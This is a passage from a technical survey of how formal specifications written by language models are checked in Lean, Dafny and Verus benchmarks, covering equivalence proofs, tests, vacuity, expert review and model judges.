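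The evaluator has four possible verdicts. An implication *holds* if the evaluator finds a proof and *does not hold* if it finds a counterexample. It *might hold* if it only passed the tests, and the result is *unknown* if Lean could not evaluate some of them. To reduce the number of unknowns, the evaluator also runs the procedure on the negation of the implication and uses that verdict if it is definite. The published scores come with a range, which counts the remaining unknowns as failures at the low end and as successes at the high end. The range does not account for "might hold" verdicts, so a specification that only passed the tests appears to earn the same credit as one with a proof.

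Sosso, Arora and Spitters note in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that VERINA's prover rarely settles whether a specification is equivalent to the reference. Most verdicts therefore come from tests. A typical problem has 5 positive and 12 negative tests, so many verdicts depend on a small sample.

VeriContest checks soundness and completeness separately. It supports soundness with a proof about judge-accepted code and checks completeness with negative tests. This avoids having to prove two logical formulas equivalent, but VeriContest therefore has no proof of completeness.

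### CLEVER's required proof

In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the English description of a problem and writes a specification in Lean. It must then prove this specification equivalent to a reference specification that it did not see while writing, and tests are not accepted as a substitute for the proof. In a second stage, the model writes a program and proves that it satisfies the reference.

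A CLEVER specification is a statement about a program f and an input x. It has no separate precondition, so any limits on the input appear inside it as an "if". Write S(f, x) for the model's specification and S₀(f, x) for the reference. The theorem to prove has this form:

∀f: [∀x: S(f, x)] ⇔ [∀x: S₀(f, x)]

In words, a program satisfies the model's specification on every input exactly when it satisfies the reference on every input.

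Problem 53, adding two integers, is the simplest case. The reference specification requires that subtracting x and y from the result leaves 0. Thakur and colleagues chose this indirect form so that a model could not copy the program from the specification. One model's specification stated directly that the result equals x + y. Rearranging the equation turns either specification into the other, and Lean's automation can do this algebra.

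Most of the problems were too hard for the models of early 2025. Given ten minutes for all the steps of a problem, the best system proved 3 of its 161 specifications equivalent to their references. Problem 53 was the only one for which any system completed both stages. The successful equivalence proofs were generally longer than the proofs about programs.

Newer systems have mostly removed this obstacle. Sosso and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 up to an hour per proof, with tools for searching Lean's library and compiling its attempts. In its first run, it proved 59 of the 161 specifications equivalent. Of the other 102 attempts, only 4 timed out, and 98 ended with an argument that the two specifications differ, usually because of an error in the reference. Sosso and colleagues audited the references and found 80 of the 161 arguably wrong, and CLEVER's makers accepted the audit.

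The gap between these results and those of the Rocq study is due partly to the models and partly to the conditions. An agent that can compile, search and revise for an hour is much more likely to find a proof than a model with three attempts. A failed proof can still mean either that the specification is not equivalent to the reference or that the prover missed a proof. But failure by a strong agent is better evidence that the two differ, especially if the agent also supplies a counterexample.

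### How two impossible specifications pass

CLEVER's theorem is true of any two specifications that no program can satisfy, even if they describe different problems, and better provers cannot fix this flaw.

The "if" inside the specification is the usual place for this to go wrong. For the array search, an author should write "if the array is in ascending order, then the program returns the first position of k". Suppose the model writes "the array is in ascending order, *and* the program returns the first position of k". Suppose the reference makes the same mistake and, in addition, requires the last position instead of the first. The theorem then follows in a few steps:

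1. Take any program f and the input [3, 2, 3]. The array is not in ascending order, so S(f, x) is false whatever f returns.
2. The statement "for all x, S(f, x)" is therefore false.
3. S₀(f, x) is false on the same input for the same reason, so "for all x, S₀(f, x)" is false as well.
4. Two false statements are equivalent. This holds for every f, so the theorem is true.

The proof never compares "first" with "last". The two specifications need not fail on the same input, because each side of the equivalence is false if its specification is impossible to satisfy for even one input.

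Claude Opus 4.6 proved two such empty equivalences, for problems 67 and 160. Problem 160 evaluates arithmetic expressions, and its equivalence is empty because a helper function supplied by the benchmark returns no value for a division by zero.

Sosso and colleagues suggest two repairs. The first is to compare the specifications input by input, which they call a pointwise statement:

∀f ∀x: S(f, x) ⇔ S₀(f, x)

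Let f be a program that returns 1 for the input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20. S accepts this result because 1 is the first position of 20, and S₀ rejects it because the last position is 3. The pointwise statement is therefore false and cannot be proved, regardless of any impossible inputs elsewhere.

This repair can be too strict for specifications that mention the program's outputs on other inputs. Thakur and colleagues give an example for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The specification requires f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1, and f(n + 2) = f(n) + f(n + 1). Only a correct program satisfies this for all n, so it is equivalent to a second specification, that f(n) is the nth Fibonacci number. But suppose a faulty program has f(0) = 5, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 6. At n = 2, the first specification accepts it because 6 = 5 + 1, whereas the second requires f(2)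 = 1. The pointwise statement therefore fails, even though the same programs satisfy both specifications. Thakur and colleagues also try to keep this style out of CLEVER, but their reason is that it gives away the algorithm.

The other repair is to supply a witness, which is a program with a proof that it satisfies the specification on every input. Sosso and colleagues propose checking a witness against each specification, but one witness is enough once CLEVER's theorem has been proved. If a program w is a witness for S, the left side of the theorem is true for w, so the right side must be true as well, and both specifications can be satisfied.

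With a witness w, the original theorem implies the pointwise one, provided that each specification concerns only the program's output on the given input. Suppose S accepts y as an answer to x, and let w′ be a program that returns y on x and agrees with w on every other input. Then w′ satisfies S everywhere, so by the theorem it satisfies S₀ everywhere, and S₀ must accept y too. The same argument with S and S₀ exchanged proves the other direction. Adding a witness also works for the Fibonacci specifications, so it is the better of the two repairs.

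CLEVER's second stage already requires the model to prove that its program satisfies the reference, which shows that the reference can be satisfied. Proving equivalence between two specifications that no program can satisfy can therefore raise a model's score for specifications, but not its score for completing both stages.

### LeetProof's comparison with VERINA

Feng and colleagues used equivalence proofs to assess the specifications LeetProof generates. They generated one for each of 188 VERINA problems, leaving out one problem whose custom data structure prevented automatic comparison. For each specification, they used Aristotle, an AI system specialised in Lean, to try to prove that the generated and reference preconditions are equivalent and that the postconditions agree on every input the generated precondition allows. Where Aristotle found no proof, they compared the specifications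 by hand.

| Outcome | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| The reference itself has a problem | 16 |
| The preconditions differ slightly, but both are defensible | 14 |
| The problem statement allows more than one reading | 3 |
| The generated postcondition is over-restrictive | 2 |
| The generated specification is incorrect | 3 |

Feng and colleagues count the first four groups as correct or defensible. They give the total as 169, but their figures add up to 183, or about 97%, which fits the accuracy they report elsewhere.

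The evidence is strongest for the 150 of the 183 that have machine-checked proofs. The other 33 verdicts rest on the judgement of people who were assessing their own system. The 14 with different preconditions are the most debatable. Some allow more inputs than the reference does. A program that is right on more inputs is also right on fewer, so this does not affect the correctness of the resulting programs, as Feng and colleagues argue. But such a specification can be unsound, because a correct program may rely on the missing limit.

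The three incorrect specifications had passed all of LeetProof's property-based tests. Two have a wrong precondition and one has a wrong postcondition. The comparison with a reference exposed these errors because it covers every input.

The comparison also helped to find 16 faulty references. Property-based testing alone found 13 of them in nine minutes. Checking equivalence with Aristotle brought the total to 16 but took about eight hours. It therefore makes sense to run the tests first and attempt proofs only for specifications that pass them.

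### Comparing the specification with the code instead

Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, do without a reference. References are expensive to write and often wrong, and their benchmark has 2,389 problems. They compare the model's specification with the model's own Dafny program c and award what they call an equivalence score if the two match exactly. For every input x that the precondition allows and every output y, this means:

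Q(x, y) ⇔ y = c(x)

Proving the equivalence from right to left is ordinary verification that the program's output satisfies the postcondition. Proving it from left to right requires showing that no other output does. To check this, Zeng and colleagues generate extra Dafny code for each program. The code picks an arbitrary value, assumes that it satisfies the specification, calls the program on the same input, and asserts that the program's result equals that value.

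Their example is a program, Max, that correctly returns the larger of two integers a and b, but whose postcondition requires only that the result be at least a. When one Dafny method calls another, the verifier uses the called method's postcondition, not its code. Here the postcondition guarantees only that the arbitrary value and the result of Max are both at least a. For a = 1 and b = 2, one could be 2 and the other 5, so Dafny cannot prove them equal and the specification earns no score. Requiring the result to be at least b as well doesn't help, because 5 still satisfies both conditions. The check succeeds once the postcondition also requires the result to be a or b.

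LeetProof also checks for a second acceptable answer, but it tries a limited number of values on about ten inputs. Here Dafny proves that there is no second answer for any input. As with the four implications, a successful proof is conclusive, but if Dafny fails to find one, the property may still hold.

Like LeetProof's search, the score requires a single acceptable output per input, so it penalises good specifications for problems with several right answers.

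The requirement can also draw attention to the wrong fault. One of the expert-written Dafny methods that failed the check collects the elements that occur in exactly one of two arrays. Zeng and colleagues note that its postcondition does not require elements of the first array to come before those of the second. That order only results from how the code loops through the arrays. More seriously, the postcondition never requires the result to contain every element that occurs in exactly one array. It therefore accepts an empty list, and would still do so if it also required that order.

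### When the specification restates faulty code

Comparing a specification with code from the same model can miss errors, because the specification may exactly describe what the wrong code does. Suppose the array search problem requires the first position of k, but the program always returns the last position and its specification requires the last position too. Dafny can verify the program and prove that the specification allows no other output, so the pair receives the equivalence score even though both are wrong.

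Wherever the code fails, such a specification accepts the wrong answer and rejects every right one, so it is both incomplete and unsound.

In VeriEquivBench's results, programs that matched their specifications were often wrong. On a set of newly invented problems, Claude 4 Sonnet produced a matching program and specification for 10.34% of the problems, with up to four attempts at each. More than half of those programs were wrong.

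Zeng and colleagues anticipate the objection and add a second step, in which a language model translates the specification back into English and the result has to match the original problem. 4.83% of the problems passed both steps. The second step rejects more than half of what the first accepts, so the link to the problem depends on a model's comparison of two English texts, not on a proof.

Benchmarks with reference specifications more directly prevent models from making the proof trivial by writing code and specification as copies of each other. For this reason, Ye and colleagues require the model in VERINA's end-to-end task to prove its program correct against the reference specification, even though it has also written its own. CLEVER's second stage has the same effect.

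The equivalence score would be much more informative if the code came with independent evidence of its correctness, as VeriContest's judge-accepted programs do. If each input has one right answer and the program is correct on every input the precondition allows, a proof that the postcondition accepts only the program's output would show that it rejects every wrong output on those inputs. Such a proof would have been impossible for the original postcondition of LeetCode 34, because it accepts [−9, −8] as well as [1, 3].

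## How many errors the different checks catch

Most studies of these checks use their own problems and models, so the checks' error rates are hard to compare across studies. VerusEval, by Wang and colleagues, runs several checks on the same specifications. Its experiment with deliberately altered specifications shows which faults the tests can and cannot find.

### Three checks on 7,081 accepted specifications

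VerusEval has 762 tasks from five existing collections, including 450 from the vericoding benchmark. Each task has a Rust program and a reference specification, and Verus accepts the two together. A model has to write its own specification and a proof. Wang and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model, prompt and workflow (the software that prompts the model and handles Verus's feedback) on every task, which produced 13,716 files.

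Verus accepted 7,134 of these files. Of the rest, 1,814 had syntax errors, 2,990 failed type checks and similar tests, and 1,778 failed at the proof. Another 53 accepted files lacked a runnable version of the function in question, which left 7,081 specifications for three further checks:

- **Vacuity:** Verus tries to prove that the specification is vacuous.
- **Tests:** The specification faces 4,716 right outputs, 4,028 wrong outputs and 2,897 invalid inputs, spread over all the tasks.
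- **Equivalence:** Verus tries to prove the four implications between the generated specification and the reference.

| Result | Specifications | Share of the 7,081 |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check finds a fault | 104 | 1.5% |
| At least one test fails | 1,672 | 23.6% |
| At least one implication remains unproved | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| At least one of the three checks raises a flag | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| No flag, but some check did not finish | 296 | 4.2% |
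| Passes all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |

A specification outside the 42.3% is not necessarily wrong, because some flags are stronger evidence of an error than others. A failed test usually gives a specific input or output on which the specification and the reference disagree, and a vacuity proof is conclusive. About 45% of the flagged specifications, or roughly 24% of all accepted ones, have evidence of this kind. For another 2,083, or 29% of all accepted ones, the only evidence is that Verus failed to prove an implication, so some of these may be equivalent to their references.

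The 23.6% that fail a test are better established as errors, but the true share of errors could be higher. Of the 4,749 specifications that passed every available test, Verus proved 78.7% complete and 71.0% sound relative to the reference. It proved 63.2% to be both, and therefore equivalent to the reference. The remaining 36.8% may or may not be equivalent.

Verus proved specifications equivalent to their references more often when it had accepted them (46.8%) than when their own proofs had failed (14.5%). But acceptance is a poor guide to which system writes better specifications. On the tasks that both attempted, Verus accepted 24 percentage points more files from DeepSeek-Reasoner than from Llama 4 Maverick, with no clear difference in soundness, completeness or equivalence. With GPT-4o, a workflow called AutoVerus had more files accepted than its rival StarVerus (77.0% against 73.4%),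 but 12.6% of the AutoVerus postconditions were provably always true, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. These are older models, so the results are more useful for judging the checks than for judging current models.

*Spec-Harness* found a similar gap for Java. Of 14,934 specifications that its verifier had accepted, only 35.6% both accepted at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. Nearly a quarter had no postcondition. Houdini, an older tool that proposes many candidate clauses and deletes those the verifier refutes, had the highest acceptance rate, 94% on one of the two benchmarks. Because the verifier never refutes a precondition, Houdini keeps contradictory ones. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input.

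### What a failed proof is worth

Over half of VerusEval's flags rest only on failed proofs, so their reliability depends on how often a failed proof reflects a real difference. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) provide data on this in *DafnyCert* for a related property, whether a specification allows only one output for each input. They call a specification strong if it does and weak if it allows more than one.

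The evidence that a specification is weak is a second program that Dafny verifies against it, along with an input on which this program and the original give different outputs. One example is a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its postcondition requires only that the result be at least zero, so a program that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

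One way to show that a specification is strong is to call the method twice on the same input and have Dafny prove, from the postcondition alone, that the results are equal.

Silva and colleagues classified the specifications of all 3,910 methods in their collection, 3,323 as weak and 587 as strong. They obtained evidence for every classification, automatically for 91.3% of the methods. These results can be used to score the older check from VeriEquivBench, which also tries to prove that only one output is possible but produces no evidence when it fails. The older check failed to find a proof for 3,195 specifications, of which 3,087 were weak and 108 were strong.

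When a proof failed, the specification was therefore weak 97% of the time. But 85% of the collection was weak, so even a failure at random was likely to fall on a weak specification. The older check failed on the same 108 of the 561 strong specifications it could process, or 19%. VerusEval uses another verifier and compares two specifications, so neither rate applies to it directly. The rates suggest that failed proofs are a useful warning where faults are common, but much less reliable in a benchmark whose specifications are mostly right.

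Neither label shows whether a specification matches its problem. Silva and colleagues found a Dafny method whose specification allowed only one output, which was not the one the task described.

### 943 specifications changed in a known direction

The specifications that models write differ from their references in unknown ways, so Wang and colleagues measured what the tests can detect by making specifications with known differences. They started with 395 accepted specifications that Verus had proved equivalent to the reference and that passed every test. They then changed either the precondition or the postcondition and left the program and the proof unchanged. Adding a clause or tightening a comparison, such as changing n ≥ 0 to n > 0, makes a condition stronger, while deleting a clause or loosening a comparison makes it weaker.

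A changed specification was kept only if Verus still accepted the file and proved that the change went in the intended direction. If the change was meant to strengthen a condition, the new version had to imply the old one. Verus also had to confirm an example that one version accepts and the other rejects. Of 3,552 candidates, 943 met these requirements.

| Change | Fault, if the reference is right | Tests that could reveal it | Detected |
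|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger precondition | Incomplete | Valid inputs | 391 of 394 |
| Weaker precondition | Unsound | Invalid inputs | 46 of 62 |
| Weaker postcondition | Incomplete | Wrong outputs | 334 of 415 |
| Stronger postcondition | Unsound | Right outputs | 0 of 72 |

The tests detected 771 of the 943 changes, or 81.8%, but that figure depends on how many changes there were of each type. With equal numbers of all four types, the same detection rates would give about 63% overall.

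Many of the missed errors come from tests that break several rules at once. In one task, the precondition requires N to be positive and an array to have exactly N elements. Deleting the first rule allows N = 0 with an empty array. But every invalid input in the test suite also had an array of the wrong length, so the weakened precondition still rejected all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend invalid inputs that each break a different rule, and wrong outputs that each violate a different part of the postcondition.

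A failed test can also point to the wrong clause. The tests with wrong outputs failed for 355 of the specifications with stronger preconditions, although their postconditions had not changed. VerusEval also counts such a test as failed if the precondition excludes the input.

Verus had already rejected 729 of 845 candidates with a weaker precondition and 691 of 948 with a stronger postcondition. With a weaker precondition, the unchanged program must handle extra inputs, and with a stronger postcondition, it must satisfy extra requirements. Some of these rejections may be failed proofs of true statements, but many will be real conflicts between the program and the specification. Verification cannot detect a stronger precondition or a weaker postcondition, because either change requires less of the program.

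A proof about a correct program exposes many of the changes that make a specification unsound, and a set of tests exposes most of those that make it incomplete, so the two checks complement each other. The exact rates apply only to small, mechanical edits. Mistakes that models or people make may be easier or harder to find.

### Why stronger postconditions escape every test

The 72 stronger postconditions passed because of how VerusEval obtains its right outputs, and more tests of the same kind would not have helped.

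Take again the version of the array search in which any position of k is right, but suppose that the reference postcondition Q₀ correctly accepts them all. The reference program returns the first position. Someone now strengthens the postcondition to Q′, which requires the first position and so accepts only 1 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with target 20. Q′ is unsound, but it passes all the tests:

1. Every right output in the test suite comes from running the reference program. For this input, the only right output in the suite is 1.
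2. Verus accepted the file with Q′, so it has proved that the program's output satisfies Q′ on every allowed input. Q′ therefore accepts every right output in the suite.
3. Q′ implies Q₀, so Q′ rejects everything that Q₀ rejects. It passes every test with a wrong output.
4. The precondition has not changed, so the invalid inputs give the same results as before.

The second step relies on Wang and colleagues' stated assumption that the program in the file returns the same outputs as the reference program on valid inputs. If this holds, only a test that labels 2 or 3 as correct could expose Q′, and the reference program never returns 2 or 3.

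A second correct program could supply such a test. Agarwal and colleagues collect correct outputs from different contestants' programs, so their tests can catch this fault. VeriContest's positive tests come from one program, which Verus has already proved to satisfy the reference postcondition. These tests can catch a model's postcondition that rejects the program's answers, but they cannot show that the reference postcondition is too strict.

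A postcondition stronger than the reference may still be correct. If Q′ rejects some output that Q₀ accepts for a valid input, and the program satisfies both, then Q₀ accepts at least two outputs for that input. Either the problem allows more than one answer and Q′ is too strict, or it allows only one and Q₀ is too loose. Neither the tests nor a failed implication can distinguish these cases.

In VerusEval's main results, the implication Q₀ ⇒ Q failed more often than any other, for 54.0% of the 3,765 specifications that the equivalence check flagged. For 42.5% of the 3,765, Verus proved the two implications needed for completeness and failed only on those needed for soundness. These generated specifications are at least as strong as their references, so the error may be in the references. Wang and colleagues used this pattern to choose references for review.

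### Checks that share a reference

The equivalence check also flagged 1,666 of the 1,672 specifications that failed a test. Because both checks depend on the same reference, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

A language model and some simple rules proposed the test cases, but their labels came from the reference, so any gaps in the reference carry over to the tests. An output counts as wrong only if the reference postcondition rejects it. An input counts as invalid if the reference precondition excludes it or the reference program crashes on it.

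Suppose the reference specification for the shortest-list task had omitted the rule that the result must come from the collection. The tests could then never include [9] as a wrong output for the lists [1, 2] and [3]. A generated specification with the same omission would pass every test, and Verus could prove it equivalent to the reference.

Verus proved 17 generated specifications both vacuous and equivalent to their references, so those references are vacuous too.

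VeriContest's tests are more independent of its specifications, because Xie and colleagues label outputs by comparing them with the judge-accepted program's outputs, without using the postcondition. This is why the tests could expose 60 faulty reference postconditions. Verus-SpecGym labels its tests with Codeforces' own verdicts, so its labels do not depend on any single program.

### Verified programs that promise almost nothing

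VerusEval found few vacuous specifications, but it explicitly asked models to write specifications. Some systems use verification mainly as a step towards ordinary code, and their users see only that the verifier accepted the result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured what that acceptance guarantees.

They reproduced a system by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula in which a model writes a program in Dafny, repairs it until Dafny accepts it, and then translates it into Python. They used the original prompts with Claude Opus 4.7 and made ten attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. They then sorted the results into three levels, each stricter than the last:

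| Level | Requirement | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% |
| 2 | The program also has at least one postcondition | 5.3% |
| 3 | A postcondition names a predicate or function that the specification defines | 1.9% |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks general properties, such as whether the program stays within the bounds of its arrays, but not whether the answer is right. 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's tests, but the proofs contributed almost nothing to that result.

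Vempaty and colleagues suspect that the cause is the example in the original prompt, which checks its results while the program runs instead of stating a postcondition. They did not test this explanation separately. On two harder benchmarks, the share at level 3 stayed below 3%, although the share with any postcondition reached 10.6% on one of them.

The 5.3% is easier to interpret than the 1.9%. A program without a postcondition has no proof that its output is right. But level 3 requires the postcondition to name something from a separate specification, so "the result equals x + y" would fail even though it fully specifies addition. A postcondition can also pass level 3 without constraining the output, by naming a predicate that is always true. Level 3 therefore doesn't test whether the postcondition or the separate specification describes the problem.

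The requirement came from a fault in the company's own system, VCG, which splits a request into components and writes a specification for each. According to *VCG*, Emergence AI's announcement of the system, an audit before release found that in about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted, the postconditions never mentioned the paired specification. Dafny had checked each proof correctly, but nothing required the proof to be about the specification that another part of the system had written. VCG now rejects such proofs, and all 18,008 verified components in Vempaty and colleagues' study meet the requirement.

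Vempaty and colleagues ran VCG on two sets of Rust problems, one of which was the LeetCode part of VeriContest. Among the programs in which every component had an accepted proof, 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed hidden tests on the VeriContest problems, and 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) did on the other set. These failures could come from faulty specifications, but also from errors in translating Dafny into Rust, in the code that connects the components, or in the tests themselves.

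The verifier had accepted the proofs of the other 1,316 VeriContest programs, and the programs had passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the programs' specifications by comparing the preconditions with VeriContest's and running the postconditions on its positive and negative tests. Only 535 specifications (40.7%) passed these checks, and 781 did not.

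## What people must still review, and how well models do it

Every check described so far compares a specification with something already formal: a program, a list of labelled outputs or another specification. The problem itself is in English, so at some point someone has to read it. Proofs and tests cannot fully settle five matters:

- Does the formula match the prose? In an example from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), the task is to find the last position at which a list of numbers drops, or −1 if it never does. One formula accepts every right answer but also accepts −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], where the right answer is 1.
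- Does the precondition allow exactly the stated inputs? LeetCode 34 allows an empty array. If its precondition required at least one element, the program would still verify, and no generated test would contain an empty array.
- Does the postcondition forbid other right answers, or dictate an algorithm? Suppose a task asks for any two positions whose numbers add up to a target. A postcondition that demands the pair ending earliest describes a left-to-right scan, not the task.
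- What does ambiguous wording mean? The "second largest number" in [5, 5, 3] could be 5 or 3.
- What does a postcondition accept if nobody can run it? "No other order of visiting these 30 cities is shorter" is clear enough, but no computer can try every order.

Outside evidence can help answer some of these questions, but someone has to notice them first. An online judge's hidden tests would probably show which number counts as second largest. A second correct program might return a different pair of positions, which would show that more than one pair is acceptable.

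### How experts reviewed VeriContest

Six experts reviewed the 915 problems that the coding agent added to VeriContest's seed problems, with at least two reviewing each problem independently. Each reviewer compared the precondition and postcondition with the problem, confirmed that the online judge had accepted the code, inspected the proof, and recorded "accept" or "revise" with a written reason.

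A third reviewer compared the first two reviewers' verdicts. A problem passed if both had accepted it and went back for correction if both had asked for revisions. If the verdicts differed, the reviewers discussed the problem and agreed on a verdict. Every revised problem went through review again.

Xie and colleagues put the average at about seven minutes per problem, or roughly 107 hours for the 915 problems. Seven minutes is not long for the median problem, which has a statement of 206 words, a specification of 26 lines and a proof of 94 lines.

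Reviews and tests together led to corrections in 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark:

| Check | Examined | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human review | 915 new problems | 45 | 4.9% |
| Negative tests | 854 postconditions that could be run | 60 | 7.0% |
| Second human review | 152 postconditions that could not be run | 13 | 8.6% |
| Precondition review by two experts | 1,006 preconditions | 14 | 1.4% |

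The first human review belongs to the second phase of construction and the tests to the third. The second review of postconditions must have come later still, because nobody knew which 152 could not be run until Post2Exe had tried to translate them. So 73 postconditions had already got past at least one expert when someone or something found them incomplete. (A few may belong to seed problems, which experts wrote and cross-checked but did not put through the same review.)

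Xie and colleagues do not say exactly when the precondition review took place. If it also came later, the first review found 45 of the 132 known faults, a little over a third. That one careful reading by specialists missed more faulty postconditions than the total number of specifications it corrected. This doesn't show that tests are better than experts at finding faults in general, because the experts went first and the tests might have caught many of the same 45.

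### Why agreement is not accuracy

In the later reviews, the two experts agreed on 131 of the 152 postconditions (86.2%) and on 993 of the 1,006 preconditions (98.7%). These results are weaker than they look because most specifications in a nearly finished benchmark are fine, so two people can agree almost all the time by accepting almost everything.

The corrections show how little the experts' objections overlapped. Of the 13 incomplete postconditions, 10 came from the 21 cases on which the experts disagreed, so in each of those ten one expert had accepted a faulty postcondition. Both experts had objected to only the other three. Counting all objections, right or wrong, each expert objected to 13.5 of the 152 postconditions on average, a share p of about 0.089. If two people object to that share at random, the chance that they agree on a given case is:

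p² + (1 − p)² ≈ 0.84

The two experts' 86.2% agreement is barely higher than if they had objected at random at the same rate. For preconditions the gap is smaller still, with 98.7% actual agreement compared with 98.5% for random objections. Fourteen preconditions needed correction, but the experts disagreed about 13 of them and both objected only to the remaining one.

A fault that both experts missed also counts as a success in agreement figures. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many were caught both times. The same method can roughly estimate how many faults two reviewers missed. If each expert found eight of the 13 incomplete postconditions, with three in common, the estimated total is 8 × 8 / 3, or about 21, which would leave about eight undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the experts worked independently and that all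 faults are equally easy to see, and it could be far off because the overlap is only three. Xie and colleagues say that subtle errors may remain.

### A fault that one expert accepted

LeetCode 1276, the burger problem, was one of the disputed cases. Let t be the number of tomato slices, c the number of cheese slices, j the number of jumbo burgers and s the number of small ones. Using up all the slices requires:

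4j + 2s = t and j + s = c

Solving these gives j = t/2 − c and s = 2c − t/2. Both are non-negative integers exactly when t is even and 2c ≤ t ≤ 4c (condition F). The original postcondition required F whenever the result had two entries, and the corrected version also requires two entries whenever F holds. Unchanged clauses determine the two numbers.

| Tomato, cheese | Result | Right answer? | Original | Corrected |
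|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 7 | [1, 6] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 16, 7 | Empty list | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 17, 4 | Empty list | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 17, 4 | Any two numbers | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The arithmetic in the original is correct, so a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. The gap is easier to see if the reviewer asks what a program would return if it did as little as the specification allows.

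### Asking a model for a verdict

A language model can read a problem and a specification in far less than seven minutes. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge specifications that the same model had written for Codeforces problems. The model saw the problem statement, a few official tests and the specification, and classified each specification as correct or incorrect. The table compares its verdicts with the results of the full set of tests for the 527 specifications that compiled.

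| Model's verdict | Passed every test (336) | Failed at least one test (191) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 310 (92.3%) | 49 (25.7%) |
| Incorrect | 26 (7.7%) | 142 (74.3%) |

The 49 are definite mistakes, because in each case the specification handles a specific input or output wrongly. The 26 are less certain, because the tests are finite and the model may have detected a fault that they missed.

The judge is a useful filter. Of the specifications it accepted, 86% passed the tests, compared with 64% of all the specifications. How much work it saves depends on how common faults are. At the same rates, a judge applied to VeriContest's specifications before any correction would flag about 98 of the 132 known faulty ones and 68 of the others. People would then read 166 specifications instead of 1,006, but would not see 34 of the faulty ones. The real figures could be worse, since a specification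 that already has a proof and an expert's approval probably contains subtler faults than a first draft. They could also be better with a newer model.

### Translating the specification back into English

A model that has just read "sort a list" is primed to interpret a formal specification as describing sorting. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that this biases the model towards judging that the specification matches the problem statement, so they split the job between two models. The first translates the specification into English without being given the problem statement. The second compares this translation with the statement and, in the basic version, is not given the specification itself.

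In one example, a Dafny method is meant to remove the front element of an array, but its postcondition has one wrong index and describes removing the last element instead. The first model, which is not told what the method is for, writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one". The second model then has two English sentences that plainly disagree.

The test set has 3,234 pairs, each with an English statement and a formal one. The formal statement is a Dafny specification in 362 pairs and a mathematical theorem in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq in the rest. Most of the faulty pairs were made by changing one side of a correct pair. Amster and colleagues also included 1,029 pairs in which they had rewritten the formula without changing its meaning, so that a judge couldn't score well just by noticing edits.

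A judge's score is the average of the share of faithful pairs it accepts and the share of faulty pairs it rejects. On the Dafny pairs, a single model that saw both texts scored 84.0%. Given a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors, the same model scored 88.9%. Blind translation scored 93.1% on the Dafny pairs and between 87.9% and 91.3% on the theorems.

Most of this last improvement came from fewer false alarms. Compared with the single model that had the list, blind translation raised the share of faulty pairs caught only from 92.3% to 94.5% in Dafny, and lowered it from 95.9% to 88.4% on the Lean theorems. The drop on the Lean theorems is a real drawback, because a missed fault usually does more harm to a benchmark than an unnecessary second look. The bias that motivated the method also seems modest, because letting the translator see the statement lowered scores by only 0.8 to 3.0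 points. The advantage almost disappeared when the strongest judge also saw the formula. The faults are mostly small edits to textbook programs or theorems, and may be easier to spot than the ones VeriContest's experts missed.

The judge should also check that a specification and the problem statement each imply the other. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), which concerns textbook theorems in Lean, reproduces instructions that tell a judge to check both whether the translation implies the original and whether the original implies the translation. If only the first holds, the formal theorem is stronger than the textbook's, which the instructions treat as acceptable. That is sensible for theorems but not for specifications, because a specification stronger than the problem can reject right answers. For example, a postcondition that demands the first position of k rejects right answers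 if the problem allows any position.

Zeng and colleagues used back-translation to check the VeriEquivBench specifications that Claude 4 Sonnet had written for LeetCode problems. They first had each specification translated into Python and ran the code on LeetCode tests, which removed 13.32% of the specifications. Grok-4 then described each specification in English. Claude 4 compared that description with the original and found a match in 82.98% of cases, which Zeng and colleagues treat as support for the method.

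This figure is weak evidence that the specifications are good, because Zeng and colleagues report no human labels and a lenient judge would produce the same figure. Models from the same family also wrote and judged the specifications. The paper describes Grok-4's task as rewriting the problem description, which suggests that Grok-4 may have seen that description when it did the translation.

### When faulty code misleads the model

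A specification writer often has a program to look at as well as the problem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied what happens when that program may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that human contestants had written for 500 competition problems, of which 500 were correct and 903 incorrect. Three models received a problem and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a specification language for C. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification.

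Verification of an incorrect program should fail if the specification is faithful. It usually did fail, but often because the specification was wrong or the proof was too hard. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that compiled and the study classed as faithful (26.0% with GPT-5.5, 24.6% with GPT-5.4 mini and 24.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro).

These percentages are approximate. Wang, Chen and colleagues classified each specification by running it on up to 40 tests. On a sample of 150, their classifications agreed only moderately with human analysis (a kappa of 0.51 to 0.57, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's 727 valid specifications, so its true share may be much higher. They also switched off the models' thinking modes, which probably lowered the scores.

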